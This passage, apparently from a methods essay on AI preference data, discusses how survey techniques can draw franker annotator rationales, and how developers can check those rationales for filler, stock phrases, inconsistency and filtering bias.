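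A principle is easier to oppose when it includes a tradeoff. "Be friendly" would probably divide people more if it read "be friendly, even if that makes the answer less direct". Some would still agree in order to look nice, but they would have to accept a less direct answer.

### When stated values and choices disagree

People can sincerely hold a value and still choose against it. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked online workers about self-driving cars that might have to sacrifice a passenger to save pedestrians. In one survey, 76% said it would be more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet people preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers. The median stated likelihood of buying a self-driving car, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59 without a law requiring such sacrifices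 and 21 with one.

The contradiction is between two things people said, since nobody in these surveys bought a car. They are unlikely to have endorsed the sacrifice only to look good, because they also admitted to the same researchers that they wouldn't want the car. They seem to have wanted one rule for everybody and an exception for themselves. PRISM participants may similarly want AI to correct people's mistakes in general, and still enjoy hearing that they themselves are right.

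The answers people choose can show whether they reward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked this in three datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Meta's Community Alignment, and Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on models' answers. They used a language model to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to openly endorsing what the user said, then compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

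| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, for example because the user is right.

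An important exception occurred when Chatbot Arena users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grading model judged invalid. The preferred answer was then more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, a gap of 23.4 percentage points. This was the largest gap in the researchers' main breakdown by type of claim. The same gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the answer that pushed back.

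One possible reason is the audience. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions and have no client to satisfy, whereas Meta paid Community Alignment's annotators and checked their explanations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have thought more about values when judging answers, while Arena voters chose what they personally liked. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and countries, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, an audience can change the choice as well as the reason, and an annotator might give an honest reason for a choice they wouldn't have made in private.

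None of this proves that raters say they want accuracy while rewarding agreement, because the explanations and the choices came from different people. HelpSteer2 annotators wrote constantly about correctness and almost never about agreement with the user, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured other people's choices. Community Alignment has both choices and explanations from the same annotators. A researcher could read the explanations from cases where the user was wrong and the annotator still chose the answer that agreed. "It supports the user" would be a frank reason. If the annotators mostly praised the answer's accuracy instead, they either believed the false claim or were giving a more respectable reason than their real one. Asking them a few factual questions afterward would help show which.

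## Getting franker answers

Suppose a quarter of annotators picked the longer of two answers mainly because it was longer, and hardly any of them wrote that down. A developer who wants them to admit it can change who reads the reasons, how the form presents unflattering reasons, or what annotators must give up to sound good. Survey researchers have tested all of these, along with methods that completely hide each person's answer. Hiding answers protects people best, but it leaves no written reasons to train on.

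### Who reads the reason

Giving people more privacy is the easiest remedy because the questions don't have to change. In 1996, Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith compared interviewers with a computer that read questions aloud through headphones. People using the computer were about one and a half times as likely to say they had ever used marijuana. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) combined 460 results covering 125,672 people and found that computerized surveys also drew more admissions than paper ones, especially about the most sensitive behavior.

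Annotators already work on a web form, so the reviewer is the main remaining audience. Blair and colleagues describe several ways to separate answers from names, including secret ballots and, in research on riots, a random code that only the researcher's home institution could match to a person. A code would suit annotation well. The vendor would hold the key, so the developer's reviewers would see the choice and the reason but not who wrote them. Unlike the hiding methods, separating names from answers doesn't reduce statistical precision.

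Complete anonymity is riskier than identifying annotators by a code. In 2012, Yphtach Lelkes, Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported three studies in which students answered questions either anonymously or not. Anonymous students sometimes admitted more, but they consistently reported less accurately and satisficed more, presumably because nobody could trace a careless answer to them. With a code, the vendor could still follow up on careless work. Whether a code would keep annotators both frank and careful is untested.

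Measures against chatbot use may reduce annotators' privacy. In their 2024 position paper, Eckman and colleagues warn that recording data such as mouse movements can raise privacy and ethical concerns. An annotator who knows the form logs every paste may assume someone is watching everything else too.

### What a promise adds

*Confidentiality assurances and response*, a 1995 review of experiments, found that stronger assurances of confidentiality had no general benefit, though they helped a little when the questions were sensitive. Lengthening the privacy statement on a US mail survey changed neither the response rate nor the answers to its sensitive questions.

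Elaborate assurances of confidentiality can backfire. Eleanor Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz found in 1992 that people who read one expected more threatening questions and were less willing to take part. Explaining a choice between two chatbot answers doesn't feel dangerous, and a page of legal protections could make it seem so.

One specific sentence of reassurance on the form is probably enough. It should say who will read the answers, because people guess differently about who is behind a survey. Blair and colleagues show this for Afrobarometer, a series of surveys in African countries. The sentence might be, "Reviewers see your reasons without your name, and your pay doesn't depend on which reason you give." The reassurance also has to be true, because annotators will soon find out if the client rejects work over reasons it dislikes.

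Some surveys tell people that researchers will check their answers. This reduces false claims of having voted, but it requires a public record to check against, and there isn't one for why somebody liked an answer.

### Excusing the answer, or asking about other people

Forgiving wording presents an embarrassing answer as normal. Brian Duff and colleagues reported in 2007 that offering acceptable excuses for not voting lowered claimed turnout by about eight percentage points in a US election survey. But in five experiments from 1997, Thomas Holtgraves, James Eck and Benjamin Lasky found that forgiving wording had few consistent effects on whether people admitted bad behavior such as littering and shoplifting. It mainly made people more willing to admit that they didn't know about something.

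This is encouraging for rationales, since "I don't really know why" is one of the admissions a developer most needs. The form could read, "People often choose for small reasons, such as length or layout, and sometimes they can't say why. What was it for you?" But naming length may prompt people to give it as their reason. As with sample reasons, a developer could test for this by mentioning length to half the annotators and layout to the other half.

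Asking annotators what other people think spares them the embarrassment of answering for themselves. Robert Fisher found in 1993 that indirect questions changed answers on matters where people wanted to look good but left answers on neutral matters about the same. However, someone who explains why "most people" would choose the longer answer may be giving an honest guess about most people, as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders could. The answers would be useful as a list of possible causes to test by editing the model's replies, but they shouldn't go into a dataset as the annotator's own reasons.

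The evidence on privacy, promises, forgiving wording and indirect questions all comes from surveys. Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods in a randomized experiment on the reasons people give in AI preference data.

### Making people give something up

A constitution has to settle which of two good things comes first when they conflict, but people don't have to make that choice when they rate principles one at a time.

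The best-known comparison of ranking and rating comes from the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of US adults. Alwin and Krosnick published the results in 1985 in *The measurement of values in surveys*, and a longer report, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, gives the details. The analysis covers 973 parents, who judged 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Some parents, chosen at random, rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The rest picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those.

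| | Ranking | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Most valued quality | Honesty | Honesty |
| Valuing independence and valuing conformity | Opposite ends of one scale | Rose together (correlation 0.68) |
| Differences between parents explained by their background | 44% | 27% |

"Background" here means education, income, occupation, race and religion.

The two methods put the qualities in nearly the same order when averaged over everyone, with a correlation of 0.97. A developer who wants only the average order of some principles can therefore use ratings, which take about a third as long. But the methods give different results for individuals. A parent who rates everything highly appears to value both obedience and independence, and the ratings can't show which one the parent would give up.

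Satisficing explains part of the difference between ratings and rankings. In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), Krosnick and Alwin excluded raters who had given almost the same score to every quality, and the results from ratings then looked more like those from rankings.

Ranking also creates some opposition by arithmetic. Each person's scores add up to a fixed total, so putting one quality higher pushes others lower. If $k$ qualities vary equally, their average correlation has to be:

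$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This figure is only about −0.08 for 13 qualities, but it is −1 for two, whatever people believe. The arithmetic guarantees that some qualities will oppose others but not which ones, so it is informative that obedience, manners and cleanliness end up on one side and curiosity and good judgment on the other.

The 44% figure doesn't prove that rankings are franker, because nobody checked how the parents treated their children. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) concluded in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are more valid than rankings. One clear advantage of ratings is that a person who cares equally about accuracy and kindness can say so. Ranking makes that person invent a difference, much as HelpSteer2's form did when it left out ties. People can also still put the noblest principle first when they rank.

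A compromise is to have people pick the most and least important principles before rating all of them. In tests with two standard lists of values, people who did this spread their ratings out more and gave fewer extreme scores.

A fixed budget of points also records how much more one thing matters than another. With 100 points and ten principles, someone can put 60 on accuracy. A bored participant can still put ten on each principle, but that is easy to spot. In a variant called quadratic voting, $n$ votes for a principle use $n^2$ points, so each extra vote takes more points than the last. Eight votes for accuracy use 64 points, which leaves 36, enough for six votes for warmth. Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues tested quadratic voting on MTurk workers in 2021. When participants had enough points, their votes matched their behavior under real incentives more closely than ordinary rating scales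 did.

People can still spend points to look good. Concrete choices make this harder, particularly when the options differ in several ways. In a conjoint experiment, researchers build each option by randomly combining features, then estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared such choices with Swiss referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. The design that matched the referendums most closely showed two applicants side by side, and its estimated effects were on average within two percentage points of those in the referendums.

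The extra features also let someone who rejects an option for an embarrassing reason point to something else. Yusaku Horiuchi, Zachary Markovich and Yamamoto tested this in 2022 by comparing options that differed in many features with options that differed only in the sensitive feature. The extra features reduced social desirability bias by about two-thirds of the sensitive feature's estimated effect.

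For the flurk message, a developer could write eight replies covering every combination of long or short, playful or formal, and with or without the request for English. Annotators would compare random pairs. If dropping the request raised a reply's chance of winning by 12 percentage points and adding three sentences raised it by 8, the developer could compare the two effects without anyone having to admit that they prefer longer replies. The annotators could still explain their choices afterward, and the developer could check whether they mention length as often as its effect suggests they should.

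Forced choices are the only remedy in this section that AI developers already use, since every preference pair is a forced choice. Bell and colleagues also used one to compare two complete lists of principles. But most preference pairs contain whatever two models happened to write, so they seldom make people choose between values. Community Alignment comes closer to doing so, because its answers deliberately reflect different values. No randomized study seems to have compared rating, ranking and point budgets for AI principles.

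### Hiding one answer among several

Blair and colleagues illustrate the list experiment with a survey after Kenya's 2007 election. The control group heard four statements about the campaign, such as that they had read the newspaper almost every day to follow it, and said only how many were true of them. Their average was 1.73. A second group heard the same list plus "You received money from a party or politician", and averaged 1.93. The difference of 0.20 means that an estimated 20% of people had received money.

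For a third group, the extra statement was that they had voted for a party because of the money. This group averaged 1.96, which gives an estimate of 23%. The share of people who sold their votes can't be larger than the share who were paid, but the published counts imply a margin of error of about ten points either way on each estimate. When asked directly, a similar share said they had received money, but clearly fewer said it had influenced them. People apparently admitted receiving the money but not being influenced by it, just as an annotator might mention that an answer was longer without admitting that the length decided their choice.

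For annotators, the harmless statements could include "I read both answers twice" and "I already knew the topic well". The extra one would be "I chose mainly by length". Some of the harmless statements should be rare, because anyone for whom the whole list is true reveals everything by giving the maximum. To estimate a share $\pi$ to within $m$ either way, the number of people needed is roughly:

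$$N = \frac{\pi(1-\pi) + 4V + 4C}{(m/1.96)^2}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the count of harmless statements, and $C$ measures how strongly that count is associated with the sensitive statement. Blair and colleagues found typical values of 0.75 for $V$ and 0.025 for $C$. If the true share is 25% and the developer wants a margin of error of three points, the numerator is 0.1875 + 3 + 0.1, so $N$ is about 14,000. Even if all 3,603 of Community Alignment's annotators took part, the margin would be about six points.

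Randomized response needs fewer people. Each annotator privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six whatever the truth, and otherwise answers honestly. If $\lambda$ is the share who say yes, the estimate is:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\lambda - 1/6}{2/3}$$

If a third say yes, the estimate is 25%. A "yes" proves nothing about the person who gave it.

| Method | People needed for ±3 points | People needed for ±5 points |
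|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 800 | 290 |
| Randomized response | 2,100 | 770 |
| Two list experiments per person | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| One list experiment | 14,000 | 5,100 |

The table assumes that the true share is 25% and that everyone follows the instructions. The second assumption is doubtful for randomized response. Some innocent people refuse to say "yes" when the die roll requires it, and an annotator may suspect that the website records the roll. *On the comprehensibility and perceived privacy protection of indirect questioning techniques* (Hoffmann, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2017) compared four indirect methods with a direct question. People felt better protected by the indirect methods but found all of them harder to understand, especially if they had less education.

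The crosswise model doesn't force anyone to answer "yes". People see the sensitive statement beside a harmless one, such as "my mother was born in January, February or March", and report only whether their answers to both are the same. *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, a review, found that the method generally produced higher estimates than direct questions, particularly on more sensitive topics. But the higher estimates may not be more accurate. Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann showed in 2017 that the method also produced estimates of several percent for things almost nobody has experienced, such as receiving a donated organ. Random answers pull the estimate toward 50%, so annotators who answer randomly because they are tired could appear to have hidden reasons that don't exist.

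### When hiding the answer is worth the cost

A list experiment often isn't worth its loss of precision, because the biases that Blair and colleagues estimated are mostly modest. According to the corrected figures in *Errata*, a list experiment with 1,000 people is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. The average bias where researchers expected underreporting was 3.5 points, so even 2,000 people are slightly too few for a typical topic. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues collected, 98 had so few people that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

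Showing that bias exists is even harder. With 1,000 people, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting bias only if it exceeds 16 points. Comparing two groups, such as new and experienced annotators, requires a difference of more than 20 points even with 2,000 people.

Social desirability bias may be weaker in online surveys. In *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, Holbrook and Krosnick found that a list experiment significantly lowered claims of having voted in a telephone survey but made no significant difference in eight internet surveys. But more carefully designed lists have since reduced false claims online as well, and indirect questioning about sexuality revealed substantial underreporting even when people answered anonymously and in private.

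An annotator's worry about pay could produce a larger bias than most survey topics do. Veselovsky and colleagues' data on admitting chatbot use suggest an 18-point error, which would easily justify a list experiment. Nobody knows how large the bias is when annotators are asked to admit to reasons such as length, and there seems to be no list experiment or randomized-response study of AI annotators' rationales.

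### Using a group's rate to check its reasons

None of these methods can produce a rationale. The developer can't tell from a count of three which three statements were true, or whether a "yes" was the person's own answer or came from the die, so they learn a percentage for the group but nothing about any one person.

The percentage can still show how often annotators leave a reason out of their rationales. Suppose a list experiment finds that 25% of annotators chose mainly by length, while 5% of the same group's rationales mention it. If everyone who mentions length is among the 25%, then 80% of the people who chose mainly by length left it out. With only 2,000 people, the list estimate would have a margin of error of eight percentage points, but the share leaving it out would still be between about 70% and 85%. The developer wouldn't know which rationales to distrust, but would have good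 grounds for checking whether "more comprehensive" answers contained more useful information before putting that phrase in a rubric.

The list experiment's estimate of 25% could also help the developer choose between simpler remedies. The developer could randomly assign annotators to a form that shows reviewers the annotator's name or one that shows only a code. If length appeared in 5% of the first group's rationales and 12% of the second's, the second group's rate would be closer to the estimate, and later annotators could use the coded form without any list experiment.

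That comparison needs care because social desirability can also distort the results of experiments. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues review ways to reduce this problem. Annotators who see length named as an acceptable reason may think the developer wants that answer. If mentions of length rose to 40%, well above the 25% in the list experiment, the new form would probably be leading some annotators to cite length when it wasn't a reason for their choice, as well as helping others admit that it was.

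## Checking the collected reasons before training

Before training on a set of rationales, a developer has to decide which to keep. Every check removes some good reasons along with the bad ones, and may remove more from some people than from others.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 rationales. An expert who read them all would find 700 that name something specific in one of the answers and fit the annotator's choice. The other 300 consist of 40 that are filler, 200 stock phrases that would fit any pair of answers, and 60 that support the answer the annotator rejected. The developer doesn't know these numbers and has only imperfect checks for finding the 300.

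### Blanks and filler

A required text box prevents blanks, but people can still type "n/a" or "good". The US National Center for Health Statistics trained a language model to find such non-answers in surveys. HHS's *Semi-Automated Nonresponse Detection for Surveys (SANDS)* describes the model as a filter for obvious cases, for use with a person in the loop.

Cibelli Hibben (2023) reports a test on 12,662 answers to a follow-up question about the pandemic. The model flagged 1,619 as non-answers, and human coders agreed on 1,372. The other 247 were real answers, including "because i sdyaty jhome", which most people would read as "because I stay home". The researchers also read 1,000 of the answers the model had passed and found 18 non-answers, such as "You asked", which implies that it missed about 199 in total. By that estimate, the model caught 87% of non-answers and correctly passed 98%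 of real answers.

On questions about vaccines, social distancing and religion, Smith reports lower figures of 83.6% and 86.5%. The drop in the second figure matters a lot when filler is rare. With the pandemic question's error rates, the model would catch 35 of the 40 filler answers in our batch and wrongly flag 19 real ones. With the rates Smith reports, it would catch 33 and wrongly flag 130. A developer who deleted everything flagged at those rates would lose about four real answers for each filler answer removed, so a person should read the flagged answers before any are deleted.

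Such a filter would also pass "Response 2 is more helpful and correct", which is probably a more common problem in annotation than filler.

### Length, time and interpretability

The length of a reason and the time spent on it are easy to measure but can be misleading. Schmidt and colleagues' 29 surveys asked 32,494 people in Germany about the country's most important political problem. The one-word answer "unemployment" counted as interpretable, while "asdf", "don't know" and refusals did not. On average, 88% of answers were interpretable.

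Length, time and interpretability often disagreed. The table gives differences after adjusting for the other characteristics in the researchers' models.

| Comparison | Length | Time taken | Interpretable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone instead of computer | 15% shorter | 14% longer | No clear difference |
| Strong attachment to a party instead of none | 8% shorter | 9% longer | Up 6 points |
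| Aged 50–59 instead of 18–29 | 5% shorter | 28% longer | Up 8 points |
| Question asked latest instead of earliest | No clear difference | 36% less | Down 8 points |

People with a strong party attachment may write less because they already know what they think. An expert annotator who writes "off-by-one error in the loop" is in the same position. When the question came late, people's answers were about as long as before, so a check on length would have missed the drop in interpretable ones. (Most of the surveys asked the question fairly early, so this estimate depends heavily on the few that didn't.)

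The length of a rationale and the time spent writing it are better for choosing which rationales to read than for deciding which to delete. Both are most useful when compared with the same annotator's usual pattern. If someone who normally takes a minute to write 20 words submits 80 words in ten seconds, they may have pasted the text from a chatbot.

Interpretability was the most informative of the three measures, and Schmidt and colleagues recommend using content measures like it. But it is a low standard for rationales, because a coder can interpret "clarity" as easily as "unemployment", even though a rubric writer can't learn from that word what was clear.

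### Themes and elaboration

A stricter test is to remove the verdict from a rationale and ask a reader which of two preference pairs it was written for. A reader given "Asks for English, which seems dismissive" would easily pick the flurk pair, but one given "clearer and more helpful" would have to guess and would be right about half the time. This test should find most of the 200 stock phrases in our batch.

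Theme counts can be unreliable because they depend heavily on the counting method. Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify themes and found coherence or clarity in 30.3% of HelpSteer2 justifications. Their keyword count put the figure for coherence at 3.5%, while a later keyword count in *HelpSteer3-Preference* put it at 66.5%. A developer who relies on a single count could therefore misjudge how much annotators care about clarity.

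Language models make this kind of coding cheap, but *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), a study of German survey answers, notes that researchers don't yet fully understand how the quality of their coding compares with that of older methods. A sensible precaution is to have two people code the same few hundred rationales and check whether the model agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. They should code themes and elaboration separately, as Smyth and colleagues did, because a rationale can list five themes and still leave out the detail that a rubric needs.

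### Duplicates

Exact duplicates are easy to find. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* reports that seven participants' accounts were 100% similar, which is hard to explain if they wrote independently.

Checking rationales for repetition takes more care because some repetition is legitimate. HelpSteer3 required annotators to begin with a set sentence, so a program should remove that sentence before comparing texts. "The code doesn't run" may also be true of dozens of answers. Repetition is more suspicious when one annotator uses the same sentence on 40 of 50 tasks than when 40 annotators each use it once.

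### Reasons that don't fit the choice

The developer can find the 60 rationales that support the rejected answer by hiding the annotator's choice and asking a reader to guess it from the rationale. When the reader guesses wrong, the annotator may have given the right reason but clicked the wrong answer, so it makes sense to send these cases back to the annotator before deleting anything.

Developers also check whether annotators agree with one another, but cleaning the data can make agreement look better than it was. Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2 with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar preferences for each task and dropped tasks where even those were far apart, and to 0.878 after they dropped tasks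 with no overall winner. Agreement had to rise because they removed the preferences that differed most, so the increase doesn't show that the removed preferences were wrong.

This also affects which reasons are kept. Suppose three annotators prefer Response 2, two slightly and one more strongly, while a fourth clearly prefers Response 1. The procedure drops the fourth preference and records a slight preference for Response 2. For the version of the dataset with one justification per task, the researchers chose at random among annotators whose own rating matched the overall one. The fourth annotator's reason could not appear there, even if only that person had noticed an error.

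### Asking the same thing twice

Repeating a question can reveal problems that a single answer can't. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a real preference should stay much the same when someone sees the same item again, reworded or in a different order. They divide responses into four kinds.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Scores for the same item swing widely for no plausible reason |
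| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot | Scores change with the wording or with what comes to mind |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | Scores make no sense, such as a high mark for an obvious failure |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not yet settled | Scores are similar across occasions, wordings and related items |

Annotator $a$'s consistency over time is the share of repeated items on which the two scores are close:

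$$\text{consistency}_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_1(x) - r_2(x)| \le \tau\,\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of repeated items, $r_1(x)$ and $r_2(x)$ are the two scores for item $x$, and $\tau$ is the largest difference that counts as close, for example 15 points on a 100-point scale. The bracket is 1 if the scores are that close and 0 otherwise. The same formula works for two wordings or two orders. For related items, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person's scores on the same value, such as privacy, are correlated.

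Researchers looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, in which people scored models' answers. The researchers compared 683 pairs of ratings that the same person had given to very similar prompts, and in 136 pairs (19.9%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. They narrowed these to 44 pairs with exactly the same prompt, answer and model, and classified each by hand. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be artifacts and 1 to be a genuine but unsettled preference.

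One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which the researchers classed as a non-attitude. Someone else gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

For the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each person gave within seven pairs of similar prompts. The scores were at least 15 points apart in 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%). In three of the pairs, the two prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of those comparisons differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100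 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues also split the PluriHarms annotators into more consistent and less consistent halves. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### How much inconsistency they really found

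Several of these figures probably overstate the problem. In at least 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs counted as inconsistent, the two answers were different, and liking one answer more than another isn't inconsistent. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold covered 43,933 pairs instead of 683 and found an inconsistency rate of 54.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. PRISM participants scored several models' answers to the same opening message, so many of the extra pairs may reflect ordinary preferences.

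The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. In four of the seven pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse than the other, so a large gap between their ratings could be correct. Under the researchers' later scoring, the gap was correct in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons, because the annotator had rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher.

One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and even those pairs may have differed. One reactor prompt asked how to raise reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the other asked for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. Annotators rated the second about 15 points lower on average. Random answers should have produced similar averages, so many annotators may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

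The 44 PRISM cases are few, and because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent, they can't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The greeting with three scores could by itself account for three of the 44. Ghafouri and colleagues used generic content, such as greetings, as one of their criteria for a non-attitude. Their finding that all 18 cases with generic content were non-attitudes, which they take as support for their categories, therefore follows partly from their own criteria. They report no second coder. The person who scored the greeting may also have been comparing it with what other models had written beside it.

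The 18.6% figure comes from a simulation in which five randomly chosen annotators decided each verdict. Drawing the five only from the consistent half, rather than from everyone, flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing them only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The published figure seems to be the sum of these, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. With only five annotators, some verdicts would also flip by chance, especially because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. Comparing these results with those from a random half of the annotators would show how many flips were due to inconsistency.

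### Looking consistent by staying near the top

Someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 will pass any repeat test with a 15-point tolerance, whether or not they read the items. The measure that Ghafouri and colleagues used to divide the PluriHarms annotators only partly avoids this problem. For each annotator $a$ and each theme $t$, such as child harm, they calculated:

$$\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

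A low ratio counts as consistent. Because the ratio divides by the annotator's own variance, rating everything near the top gives no special advantage, but doing so only within certain themes still does. Suppose two annotators both have a variance of 900 in random sets of five prompts. On five prompts about child harm, one gives 95, 100, 100, 100 and 100, which has a variance of 5 and a ratio of about 0.01. The other gives 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100, which has a variance of 562.5 and a ratio of about 0.63. The second annotator looks far less consistent but may just have noticed that some of the prompts are worse than others.

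This could explain at least part of why the "consistent" annotators gave higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues take the same pattern as evidence that unstable judgments are more permissive. Having people rate the same prompts twice would help test these explanations, particularly with prompts they first rated near the middle of the scale.

### What exact repeats have found

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which annotators judged identical pairs of answers twice and nobody had to guess what they had been thinking. The ten annotators returned after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result supports the worry that many preferences are unstable.

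People can be more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the first. One point is a wide margin on that scale, and judging similarity may be easier than deciding what one likes.

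Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, a 5% rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeating items at this rate is enough to estimate the consistency of a whole dataset, but 20 repeats are too few to judge one person. Someone whose true rate of agreement with their own earlier answers is 80% could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95%.

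It is also unclear what to do with the results. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or downweighting unreliable ratings, but say it is still an open question whether this improves a reward model.

### Repeating the request for a reason

All of these tests used ratings or choices. To extend them to rationales, a developer could show an annotator the same pair a few days later, hide the earlier answers, and ask for both a choice and a reason. A reader who doesn't know who wrote the reasons would then judge whether the old and new ones make the same point.

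| | Same point both times | Different points |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice | A settled reason, or a stock phrase | Several real reasons, or a new justification each time |
| Opposite choices | A stock phrase that fits either answer | No settled preference, or a change of mind |

Someone who gives a different reason when asked again may have disliked both the snark and the request for English and remembered only one each time, so the change isn't necessarily a bad sign.

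The developer can also compare reasons the annotator wrote for different pairs, to separate settled reasons from stock phrases. If an annotator makes the same point on 60% of repeated pairs but only 15% of unrelated ones, the 45-point difference suggests that the reasons depend on the answers. For an annotator who always writes "clearer", both rates are 100% and the difference is zero.

Swapping the two answers would test whether their order affects the choice. An annotator who calls Response 2 "clearer" both before and after the swap may be responding to its position. The form could also ask half the annotators what was good about the answer they chose and the other half what was wrong with the one they rejected, to see whether the two questions bring out the same differences.

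### Reasons that are consistent but false

An annotator who always chooses the longer answer and always writes that it was more respectful will pass all of these tests, because both the choice and the reason are stable. The reason may even be specific, since a longer answer usually contains a polite phrase to cite. If 100 of the 700 good rationales in our batch are of this kind, the checks will remove them only by chance.

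Social desirability could make annotators look more consistent, because the respectable answer is the same every time. An annotator who honestly reports a mixed reaction may mention length one day and tone the next.

Consistency also can't show whether annotators understand a question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one person who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both could answer consistently for years. This may have happened in the similarity study, where annotators barely changed their own ratings but agreed only weakly with one another about how similar two answers were in meaning (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Interviewing annotators about how they interpret such words would help. To detect flattering reasons, the developer would have to edit the answers and see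 whether the annotators' choices change.

### Whose reasons remain

Filters for length and fluency can remove good reasons from some groups much more often than from others. Suppose that 200 of our 1,000 rationales come from people writing in a second language, and that their reasons are as good as everyone else's, so they wrote 140 of the 700 good ones. The developer considers three checks:

- A ten-word minimum removes 10% of the good rationales by first-language writers and 40% of those by second-language writers, who write shorter sentences. It catches 100 of the 300 poor ones.
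- A grammar score removes 5% and 50% of the good ones, and catches 50 poor ones.
- A trained reader, who ignores grammar and looks for a specific point that fits the choice, wrongly removes 5% from each group and catches 240 poor ones.

| Check | Poor rationales missed | Good rationales removed | Second-language share of the good ones left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | 20% |
| Ten-word minimum | 200 | 112 | 14% |
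| Grammar score | 250 | 98 | 12% |
| Trained reader | 60 | 35 | 20% |

With these invented rates, the grammar score removes almost twice as many good rationales as poor ones. The ten-word minimum would also delete "asks for English, which seems dismissive". A developer can find the real rates by having people read a random sample of what each check removed and what it kept, as the health statistics researchers did with their 1,000 answers.

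Even an accurate filter can change who is represented, because some groups give fewer usable answers. In Schmidt and colleagues' surveys, people aged 18 to 29 were about 8 percentage points less likely than those over 60 to give an interpretable answer, and people with little interest in politics were about 13 points less likely than those with a lot. Some people are missing before any filtering starts. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* links willingness to answer open-ended questions to demographics and to the device people use.

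A filter can also change the opinions in a dataset without noticeably changing the mix of annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in annotators' consistency. Removing the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators would therefore leave a similar mix of people, but it would raise the average harm rating by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the more and less consistent halves.

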